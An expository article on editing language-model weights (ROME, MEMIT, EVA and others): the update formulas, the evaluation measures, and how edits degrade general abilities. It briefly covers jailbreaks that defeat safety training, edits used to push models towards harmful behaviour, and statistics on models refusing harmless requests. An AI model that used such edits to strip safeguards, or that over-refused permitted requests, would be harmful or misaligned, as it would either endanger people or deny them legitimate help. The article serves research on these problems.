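# Can Targeted Edits Make a Language Model Safer Without Weakening Its Other Abilities?

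## What it means to edit an ability into a language model

Model editing techniques change a trained language model by rewriting a small, chosen part of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Researchers developed these techniques to correct single facts. For example, if a country elects a new president and the model still names the old one, an edit can supply the new name without another round of training. Later work has applied the same idea to broader abilities, mainly refusing harmful requests, but also mathematics and specialist skills. Such edits would be useful if they could strengthen one ability without changing the others. It is unclear whether they can, because different pieces of knowledge in these models seem to be spread across many weights and entangled with each other.

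### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals the same way it generates recipes or proofs.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many editing experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in this model), and each layer adds something to it. Each layer has two parts. The first part, the attention heads, moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "she" can take in information from the name it stands for. The second part, called the feed-forward layer, processes each position on its own. All these steps use matrices, whose entries are called weights.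 Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Training sets their values, which do not change in ordinary use.

Most methods that edit weights directly change the last matrix of a feed-forward layer. The earlier part of the layer produces a vector called the key, *k*. The last matrix, *W*, multiplies the key to give another vector, the value, so *v = Wk*. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this step is linear, so an editor can change which value a key gets by solving a linear equation. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such matrix holds about 59 million weights, under 1 per cent of the model's total. Much editing research treats the matrix as a memory that one can look things up in. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the experiments behind this view, but also reports the objection that individual neurons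 may respond to recognizable patterns without "storing" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

### Other ways to change what a model does

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and can change every weight. It needs a lot of computing power and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites earlier abilities.

Low-rank fine-tuning reduces how many numbers have to be trained. *LoRA* (2021), which gave the method its usual name, freezes the original matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added as a correction: *W = W*₀ *+ BA*. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*₀. A developer can keep the correction separate and removable or add it to *W*₀ permanently. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation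 Models* (2025) notes that a model with the correction permanently added runs no slower than before.

Steering alters the vectors while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. *EasyEdit2* (2025), a software toolkit, applies it to safety, emotion, personality and reasoning, among other things. *SAKE* (2025) adds a check on each incoming prompt, so that the model's answer stays the same if the prompt falls outside the scope of the intended change. Loosening the check's threshold catches more rewordings of the target question, but also more unrelated questions.

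Retrieval changes only the text the model reads. A search step finds relevant new information and places it in the prompt. This is a serious alternative to editing for updating facts. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a simple retrieval baseline did better than every weight-changing method they tried, though it made answers slower.

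| Intervention | What changes | Permanent? | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Yes | None |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | Only after merging | None after merging |
| Steering | Vectors, while the model runs | No | Some |
| Retrieval | The text in the prompt | No | Search and a longer prompt |
| Model editing | A chosen part of the weights | Yes | None |

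The boundary between editing and other methods is not sharp. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts some methods as editing even though they leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections in an outside memory. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning confined to one feed-forward layer performed best overall. An edit differs from fine-tuning mostly in how much of the model it changes and how deliberately someone chose which part to change.

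Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them again, so an edit is "permanent" only in the sense that there is no prompt to delete and no filter to switch off. Zhang and colleagues argue that users cannot get around an edit even if they have the weights, which is right only in this sense. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used the same editing methods to push models towards harmful behaviour as well as away from it.

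Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, publish it, and then learn of new jailbreaks, prompts or images that make it comply anyway. Wang and colleagues argue in *EVA* that another round of safety fine-tuning is expensive at that point and that outside filters delay every answer. Editing the model instead needs little data (in one method, a single harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply) and adds nothing to the running cost. The edit itself can also be fast. When Yao and colleagues timed ten factual edits on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the two leading locate-then-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT, each took about two and a half minutes. But both methods first need statistics about the model, which can take hours or days to compute.

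### Facts, behaviours and skills

A fact is convenient to edit because it has a standard form, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the subject is Watts Humphrey, the relation is the university he attended, and the object is Trinity College. The edit replaces Trinity College with the University of Michigan. The editor can use the subject's name to find where in the prompt to look, and there is one right answer to write in.

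Refusal doesn't fit the subject-and-object form of a factual edit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, observe that existing methods use the subject of a sentence to find where to edit, while a jailbreak may run to several sentences with no clear subject. The harm lies in the meaning of the whole passage. Huang and colleagues still wrote behaviour edits in the factual form, with a moral scenario as the subject and the model's conduct as the object. This worked on the scenarios they edited, and a single edit could also shift the model's moral judgements across many others. Such a spread would count as damage when editing facts, but it is part of the purpose of editing behaviour, provided the shift goes the right way and stops where it should.

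Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat show some of the difficulty. ROME succeeded on 97 per cent of edits that inserted recent facts. On edits meant to change the sentiment the model expressed about a topic, ROME scored 46 and no method reached 63. Another task was to make the model reply "I don't know" to questions about private details, which is close to a refusal. ROME succeeded in 85 per cent of cases, but only about half of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. The sentiment and factual scores are different measures, so the size of the gap between them means little, although its direction fits the argument.

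A refusal edit has to cover harmful requests that nobody can list in advance, without also covering harmless requests that use the same words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests this distinction with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, contrasting requests such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Llama 2, with the system prompt that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts. Adding a safety instruction to the Mistral model's prompt reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8 to 9.6 per cent. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

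More recently, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) targeted the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests by pairing prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion that the model should refuse. Training on these pairs sharply reduced mistaken refusals while refusals of the target requests stayed high, so reducing one kind of error need not increase the other by the same amount. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found similar evidence when they tested 21 open models. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with toxic ones (*r* = −0.032), so a model that refuses a lot may simply have its boundary in the wrong place. Airavata-7B refused 40.70 per cent of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of toxic ones, while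 Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80 per cent of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16 per cent of toxic ones.

Skills are even harder to specify. Editing a model to answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24 will not make it any better at 18 × 24. A mathematical skill is the procedure for reaching right answers, and no single value can represent a procedure. An edit meant to improve a skill therefore has to strengthen something the model already partly does, or move it to where it is useful.

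### How researchers measure an edit

Four of the standard measures come from fact editing. The other three matter more once the target is a behaviour.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct answers to the edit's own prompt | "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" now gets "University of Michigan" |
| Generalization | Correct answers to rewordings | "Where did Watts Humphrey study?" gets the new answer too |
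| Locality | Unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same | "What type of music does Hamid Drake play?" gets the same answer as before |
| Portability | Correct answers to questions that depend on the edit | Asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, the model now gives Ann Arbor, not Dublin |
| Attack success rate | Harmful test requests that get a harmful answer | 12 harmful answers to 100 jailbreak prompts make 12 per cent |
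| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model refuses | The model declines to say where to buy a can of coke |
| General abilities | Scores on ordinary tasks before and after the edit | A model that solved 80 of 100 mathematics problems still solves about 80 |

The Humphrey questions on reliability and portability come from Yao and colleagues, the Hamid Drake question from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), and the can of coke example from Röttger and colleagues.

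Reliability, generalization, portability and locality are averages over a set of test prompts. If *f* is the original model and *f′* the edited one, reliability is the share of edit prompts *x* for which *f′(x)* equals the new target answer. Generalization applies the same rule to rewordings of those prompts, and portability applies it to questions that depend on the edit. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which *f′(x) = f(x)*, whether or not the original answer was right. Because locality doesn't measure correctness, general abilities need separate tests scored against correct answers. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses four tasks, including open-domain question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ren and colleagues use mathematical reasoning.

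Attack success rate is probably the number in the table that is hardest to compare between papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as successful, and show how much it depends on the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries, and a paper could report either figure. The judge may be a person, another language model or a crude search for stock phrases. Hasan and Biswas compared two language models as judges and found that they agreed closely on over-refusal but varied substantially on harmful compliance. A gap of a few points between two papers that used different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

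### The two tests

Together, these measures test whether an edit improves its target on inputs that weren't used to make the edit, and whether everything else stays the same.

For safety edits, Wang and colleagues break the first test into steps in their detoxification study. They make an edit using one harmful question wrapped in one attack prompt. Then they try the question without the attack, the same question with a different attack, a different question with the same attack, and a new question with a new attack. Only the last combination is entirely new, and an edit that depends on the wording of its example should fail there first.

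The second test can never be complete, because "everything else" covers every other prompt anyone might type. Researchers have to test a sample, and their results depend largely on which prompts they choose. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) separates easy cases from hard ones. A hard out-of-scope example closely resembles the edited case but should keep its old answer. For a refusal edit, the hard examples are harmless requests that contain alarming words. An edited model could keep its scores on trivia and summarization but refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, and a locality check on random questions would probably miss this.

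Either test is easy to pass on its own, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and an unedited model has perfect locality.

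## How a weight edit is calculated

Locate-then-edit methods use a single calculation to try to change a matrix enough to produce the new answer, with a penalty for disturbing the matrix's other outputs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to MEMIT, which writes thousands at once. Newer editors mostly refine these two methods. *SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of steps and names ROME and MEMIT as the methods that later ones, such as NSE and AlphaEdit, build on.

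### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Much of the evidence that feed-forward layers work like memories comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a set of weights that determines which inputs activate it, and a column of the layer's last matrix that it adds to the output when active. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to fragments ending in a time range, and another to fragments about television shows.

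The link between a neuron's input pattern and its output was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's column favoured most matched the word that followed its top fragment in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, far above chance (0.0004 per cent). In the lower ten layers there was almost no match. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so it would be wrong to picture each neuron as holding one memory.

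ROME uses a coarser description, treating the activity of all the neurons together as one key, which the last matrix turns into one value. Calculating an edit requires only this step, *v = Wk*, and a key that differs enough from the keys of other inputs. Newer models, as Wang and colleagues describe in *EVA*, compute the key by multiplying two transformed copies of the input, entry by entry, but the last step is the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key has 14,336 entries and the value has 4,096.

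### Choosing the layer

The ROME paper uses causal tracing to choose where to edit. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that vector carries information that matters for the fact.

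Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore edits feed-forward layers in the middle of the model and takes its key from the end of the subject's name.

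Meng and colleagues then tried edits at many layers and tokens, and the edits generalized best in roughly the region they had found by tracing. Some cases differ from the average, though. When the model recalled the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", the first word of the name mattered most and the last word hardly mattered. A later section discusses whether any such search finds the right place to edit a behaviour like refusal.

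### Finding the key and the value

The editor gets the key by running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and recording the vector that enters the last matrix. This vector depends partly on the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings. *EVA* adapts this step to harmful requests. Another language model identifies the word that expresses the harmful intent, such as "hack", and the editor averages the key for that word over several sentences that contain it.

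The value is harder to calculate, because nobody knows in advance which 4,096 numbers will make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". With all weights frozen, the editor replaces the layer's output with a trial vector and measures how likely the new answer becomes. It then improves the vector using gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error. ROME also tries to keep the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location.

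For a safety edit, *EVA* uses a refusal as the target answer and a set of harmless prompts for the second goal. In both cases the result is a target value *v\**. The layer's output needs to change by *r = v\* − Wk*, the difference between the target and the matrix's current output.

### Changing the matrix

Infinitely many matrices return *v\** for the key *k*, and they differ in what they return for every other key. MEMIT picks one by least squares. It looks for the change to the matrix, Δ, that minimizes the sum of two errors:

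- the squared movement of the layer's output, added up over keys from ordinary text
- the squared gap between the change that each edit achieves and the change it was meant to achieve.

Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives Δ(*C + KKᵀ*) = *RKᵀ*, and so

*W′ = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W*, *W′* | The matrix before and after the edit |
| *K* | The new keys, one column per edit |
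| *R* | The wanted changes in output, one column per edit |
| *C* | The covariance of keys from ordinary text, which records how strongly that text uses each direction |
| ᵀ, ⁻¹ | Transpose (rows become columns) and inverse (the matrix counterpart of dividing) |

The matrix *C* limits the edit's effect on how the model handles ordinary text. To compute it, the editor multiplies each key *k* from ordinary text by its transpose, giving *kkᵀ*, and combines the results. If ordinary text often produces keys that point in some direction, *C* is large in that direction, and its inverse makes the edit small there.

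MEMIT's formula can be derived from the goal that the edited matrix keep returning whatever the original returned on ordinary text. On this reading, the formula preserves the layer's present outputs, right or wrong, just as locality does. MEMIT's own derivation instead assumes that training left *W* as the best least-squares fit to everything the layer had learned, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) repeats this assumption. The assumption is hard to test, because nobody has a list of what the layer learned, but the formula doesn't depend on it.

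For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied the average by a factor λ of 15,000. This factor, which someone has to choose, sets how much weight is given to preserving old behaviour relative to making new edits. When they raised it, unrelated answers were better preserved and the text stayed more fluent, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer worked on reworded prompts. The overall score was highest at a λ of about 10,000.

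### A worked example

Suppose keys have only two entries. Ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once, so *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should change the output for a new key, *k* = (1, 1), by *r*.

Adding *kkᵀ*, a matrix of four ones, to *C* gives a matrix with rows (10, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 10), all divided by 19. Multiplying *kᵀ* by this inverse gives (1/19, 9/19), so the edit adds *r* × (1/19, 9/19) to the weight matrix. For any key, the edit changes the output by *r* times the sum of 1/19 of the key's first entry and 9/19 of its second.

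The output for the new key moves by 1/19 + 9/19 = 10/19 of the wanted change, a little over half. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by *r*/19, about 5 per cent of *r*, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 9*r*/19, about 47 per cent.

ROME's calculation differs only in requiring the new key to produce exactly the new value. Among the changes that do this, it chooses the one that disturbs ordinary text least. Its change to the matrix is *r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ* divided by the number *kᵀC⁻¹k*, which here is *r* × (1/10, 9/10). The table compares both methods with an exact edit that ignores *C* and makes the smallest possible change to the matrix.

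| Edit | New key (1, 1) | Common key (1, 0) | Rare key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring *C* | *r* | *r*/2 | *r*/2 |
| ROME | *r* | *r*/10 | 9*r*/10 |
| MEMIT, one layer | 10*r*/19 | *r*/19 | 9*r*/19 |

Using *C* reduces the total squared disturbance over the ten ordinary keys from 2.5 (in units of *r* squared) for the edit that ignores *C* to 0.9 for ROME. But ROME does this by moving the rare key almost as far as the key it was meant to change. Both formulas disturb keys that are common in the sample text less, and rarer keys more.

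*C* gives more weight to uses of the layer that are common in the sample, even if rarer ones matter more. Wikipedia contains little conversation or computer code and very few refusals, so a *C* computed from it gives those uses little weight. Someone making an edit could choose a different sample, or forbid certain changes outright instead of penalizing them. AlphaEdit forbids them through null-space projection, which a later section explains.

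### From one fact to many

With one fact and one layer, MEMIT's edit is ROME's edit scaled down. Both change the layer's outputs for the common and rare keys in a ratio of one to nine, but MEMIT moves the output for the edited fact only 10/19 of the way to its target. Making *C* ten times larger would not change the ratio, but it would reduce the fraction from 10/19 to 1/10.

MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading the edit over several layers, so no single matrix has to change very much. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The change at layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target at layer 8. MEMIT then runs the model again, because the first change has altered the keys at every later layer. The change at layer 4 is meant to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8, where the change is meant to close all of it.

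The two methods also handle large numbers of edits differently. ROME applies edits one after another, each to a matrix already altered by the earlier ones, while MEMIT puts all the keys into *K* and solves for all the edits together. Meng and colleagues tested both on GPT-J with 10,000 real facts in question form. MEMIT got 96.7 per cent of the edited questions right and ROME 21.0 per cent. MEMIT's edits barely changed the model's score on unrelated questions, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent, while ROME's cut it to 0.9 per cent.

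The ranking of the methods is less clear for small numbers of edits. On a separate test with false facts, ROME worked well for up to ten edits, and its edits carried over to rewordings better than MEMIT's, though they were slightly less specific. This has been attributed to ROME's exact constraint.

Both methods have limits that matter more when the target is an ability. An edit works in only one direction, so teaching the model that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple does not teach it that the chief executive of Apple is Tim Cook. According to the MEMIT paper, its way of representing knowledge also does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge. But the formula doesn't depend on what the keys and values represent, so later researchers have been able to reuse it for behaviour. *EVA* applies it with harmful words as keys and refusals as the target. *SAME* keeps the formula's overall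 form but adds a null-space projection and, in the last edited layer, a term that pushes the output from the model's representation of a harmful request towards a safer one.

### Other ways to write a change

Several methods in later sections choose a part of the model, as ROME does, but change it by other means.

| Way of writing the change | Weights that change | What limits the side effects |
|---|---|---|
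| Least-squares update | Last feed-forward matrix in one or more layers | The covariance *C* |
| A few gradient steps on one layer | Last feed-forward matrix in that layer | A penalty for changed answers to a harmless prompt |
| Gradient steps on selected components | Chosen attention heads and neurons | The small number of components and steps |
| Multiplication by a constant | Chosen heads, neurons or single weights | The choice of weights and the size of the constant |

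DINM, the method Wang and colleagues proposed in their detoxification study, takes a few gradient steps on one layer. To choose the layer, it compares the vectors that a safe and an unsafe reply to the same harmful request produce at each layer, and picks the one where they are furthest apart. It then adjusts only the last feed-forward matrix in that layer to make the safe reply more likely. A second term in the error penalizes any change in the model's answer to an ordinary question.

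DINM doesn't need to search for a target value, because its gradient steps change the matrix directly. But it has no equivalent of *C*. A plain gradient step changes the matrix along the keys of the training example, regardless of how often other text uses the same directions. In the worked example, such a step would affect the common key and the rare key equally. DINM therefore has to rely on the ordinary question and on stopping early to protect the model's other abilities. It also adds a short instruction to the end of every user's request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable, so some of its effect may come from the prompt and not from the edit.

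In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply gradient steps only to selected components. They want to improve mathematical reasoning, which has no subject to look up, so they first search for the point where a solution goes wrong. They generate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and find the token that switches the model from one to the other. In one problem about schoolchildren, the error began at the word "no", where the right solution had "the".

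Next they look for the components that raise the right token's score. They attach an adjustable switch to every attention head and neuron, which doubles the component's output when fully on. They train the switches to raise the model's score for the right token relative to the wrong one, with a penalty that keeps most switches off. They then update only the components whose switches stay on, for up to 50 gradient steps. In the smallest case, this changed 1.59 per cent of components.

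The simplest of these methods is to multiply the chosen weights by a constant, which leaves nothing to solve or train. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) score each weight by its size times the typical strength of the input it multiplies, once on mathematics problems and once on general language tasks. They then multiply the weights that score highly on mathematics but not on general language by 1.1 in small models or by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B.

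In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) use much larger factors to strengthen refusal. They double the output weights of the 3 per cent of attention heads that respond most to harmful words and the 3 per cent that contribute most to refusals. In some models they also multiply the output weights of the top 1 per cent of "safety neurons" by 1.5.

A least-squares edit can give a key an entirely new value, but multiplication can only strengthen or weaken what a component already contributes. The multiplication also applies to every input that activates the component. If a head responds to "bomb" in both a request for instructions and a history question, doubling its output affects both.

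## How edits damage abilities they were not aimed at

An edit changes a matrix that the model also uses for other inputs, so it can spoil unrelated answers. Early editing papers reported near-perfect success and little damage of this kind. Other researchers then let edited models write freely and applied many edits in a row. They found that the edits worked much less well and could destroy a model's general abilities.

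### Why early tests looked so good

Many early papers tested edits by teacher forcing. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The tester checks whether the model's most likely first token is correct, then adds the correct token to the text even if the model predicted a different one, and repeats this for each token in the name. An early mistake therefore can't cause later ones, and the test stops where the correct answer stops. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own tokens, including any wrong ones, and nobody cuts its answer to the right length.

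In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these conditions had inflated the results. They used two older editing datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and assembled a third, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering datasets. They applied six editing methods to three models with seven or eight billion weights, starting each edit from an unedited copy of the model, and scored every edit under two sets of conditions.

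| Part of the test | Usual conditions in editing papers | Realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | The question with a task instruction |
| Writing | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| End of the answer | The length of the correct answer | A natural stopping point, such as a full stop |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another language model judges the answer |

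On QAEdit, average success fell from 95.6 per cent under the usual conditions to 38.9 per cent under realistic ones. It also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit were not the main cause. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on QAEdit, ROME's success fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent. GRACE, which stores its edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, fell from 98.3 to 1.2 per cent.

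Yang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, changing one condition at a time. Teacher forcing explained only part of the fall. With the question alone as the prompt, letting the model write freely reduced ROME's score only from 98.5 to 96.7 per cent. Letting it write past the length of the correct answer reduced the score from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted it. One correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. When the prompt included an instruction, letting the model write freely lowered ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting it continue until it stopped naturally lowered the score by about 23.

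A test of refusals would have the same weakness if it checked only the first few words of each answer. It would count an answer as safe even if the model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful instructions.

All these results come from single edits. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model one after another, average success under realistic conditions was about 9 per cent. ROME scored 0.1 per cent on each of the three models. Ordinary fine-tuning confined to one feed-forward layer did best, scoring between 23 and 53 per cent depending on the model. GRACE left all unrelated answers unchanged, but no other method preserved more than 21 per cent of them.

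Part of the problem is that later edits undo earlier ones. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and rechecked the old batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply. This fits the formulas in the previous section, where *C* protects keys from ordinary text but gives no special protection to the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT did best when it could solve for all its edits together in one batch. Even so, no method that could handle batches reached 30 per cent on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, at any batch size. MEMIT had done far better with 10,000 edits in its original test, though the model and the scoring were different.

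### How small a loss a test can detect

Damage can also go unnoticed because a test has too few questions. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and a researcher tests it before and after an edit, each time on a new random sample. The two scores will differ somewhat by chance even if the edit did nothing. For accuracy *p* and *n* questions per run, 95 per cent of these chance differences fall within

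*1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)*

With *p* = 0.8, the formula gives 2.5 percentage points for 2,000 questions and 7.8 for 200. A smaller drop can't be distinguished from chance, and the test would detect a true loss of exactly this size only about half the time. For the test to detect a loss four times out of five, the loss would have to be about 3.5 points with 2,000 questions or 11 points with 200.

These margins are large compared with the harm a single edit might do. If each edit lowered the score by a tenth of a point, no test of this size would detect the loss from one edit, but 100 such edits could lower it by 10 points.

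A better test is to give the original and edited models the same questions and count the answers that change. Suppose an edit turns 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right on a test of 2,000 questions. The net loss is 1.5 points, which is too small to detect by comparing two separate runs. But if the edit had no real effect on accuracy, changes in both directions would be about equally common, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Overall scores don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so a paper has to report those counts too.

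### The first studies of general abilities

Two studies from 2024 found damage far too large to be chance. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models. Their eight tasks included mathematical reasoning, summarization, dialogue, question answering and sentiment analysis. One method, KN, searches for the neurons most closely linked to a fact and changes those. A single KN edit, which altered less than 1 per cent of the weights, reduced LLaMA-1 7B to nearly zero on every task. ROME did its damage more gradually, with scores fluctuating and then falling as edits accumulated. When Gu and colleagues put more facts into a single MEND or MEMIT edit, scores usually fell too. (MEND trains a separate network to predict the weight change.)

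Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how many edits a model could take before its other abilities declined. The table gives Llama-2-7B's percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

| Edits, one after another | ROME: MMLU | ROME: GSM8K | MEMIT: MMLU | MEMIT: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
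| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | not reported | not reported | 0 | 0 |

The small rises on GSM8K could be due to chance, given its 1,319 questions, but the later falls are too large for that. On a problem about a program's total downloads over three months, the unedited model correctly answered 366. After 50 ROME edits, it still wrote readable sentences but answered 9. After 10,000 edits, models returned empty strings or random characters whatever the prompt, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect".

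The number of edits it took to ruin a model's scores depended heavily on the model. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, left Llama-2-7B's scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero within 20. MEND also seemed harmless to Llama-2-7B after 1,000 edits, but Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 MEND edits to the chat version of that model, the edits had failed and unrelated answers had changed. The two studies used different facts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also tested mainly general abilities and did not measure how many of the edits had worked, so a method that barely changed the model would have looked very safe.

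Li and colleagues offer much weaker evidence for their conclusion that a few dozen edits can also weaken a model's safety. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognizes hateful text. Neither test contains harmful requests that the model should refuse. After 20 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B-Chat's TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2 to 29.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 817 questions. After 50 edits the score was 25.0, but by then the model had also lost about two-fifths of its MMLU score, so the drop may reflect general damage.

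The ToxiGen scores sometimes rose as models broke down. Mistral-7B's score rose from 42.5 to 56.7 per cent after 100 ROME edits, but by then it scored zero on all four general tests. Badly damaged models repeatedly scored either 43.3 or 56.7 per cent. These numbers add up to 100, as they would if each model gave every text the same label. A later section covers better evidence on safety, including how thousands of harmless edits affect refusals.

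### An explanation from weak directions

Researchers have offered different explanations for why such small changes to the weights do so much harm. Gu and colleagues thought that the edits changed the weights too much and fitted the new facts too closely. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of an edit that are largest relative to the original weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that even a small edit can be large relative to directions that the model barely uses.

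The researchers ran 100,000 prompts through a model and recorded the output of a feed-forward layer for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each output is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The points spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Singular value decomposition finds 4,096 perpendicular directions and gives each a number σ*ₖ*, which is large if the outputs vary a lot in direction *k*. With *n* prompts, the typical size of the output in that direction is σ*ₖ*/√*n*.

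If an edit moves the output by *cₖ* in direction *k*, the size of that change relative to the usual signal is

*Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ*

An *Rₖ* of 0.1 means the edit moved the output by a tenth of its usual size in that direction. Above 1, the change is larger than the output's usual size. The table gives some of the measurements for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its last column, the effective rank, roughly measures how many directions the outputs substantially use.

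| Layer | Largest σ | Smallest σ | Largest divided by smallest | Effective rank, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 57 million | 3,249 |
| 15 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4.2 million | 3,177 |
| 30 | 4,922 | 0.000039 | 128 million | 2,066 |
| 31 | 13,003 | 0.0031 | 4.3 million | 1,023 |

In layer 5, the typical output is about 0.6 in the strongest direction and about 0.00000001 in the weakest. If an edit moves the output by 0.01 in both, *Rₖ* is about 0.016 in the strongest direction and more than 900,000 in the weakest.

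The editing formulas don't prevent this. A ROME edit moves the output of the edited matrix along a single vector, *r*, and only the distance depends on the input. The matrix *C* limits how far the output moves for common keys, but it doesn't restrict the direction of *r*. If *r* has even a small component in a weak direction, the change there can be much larger than the original signal.

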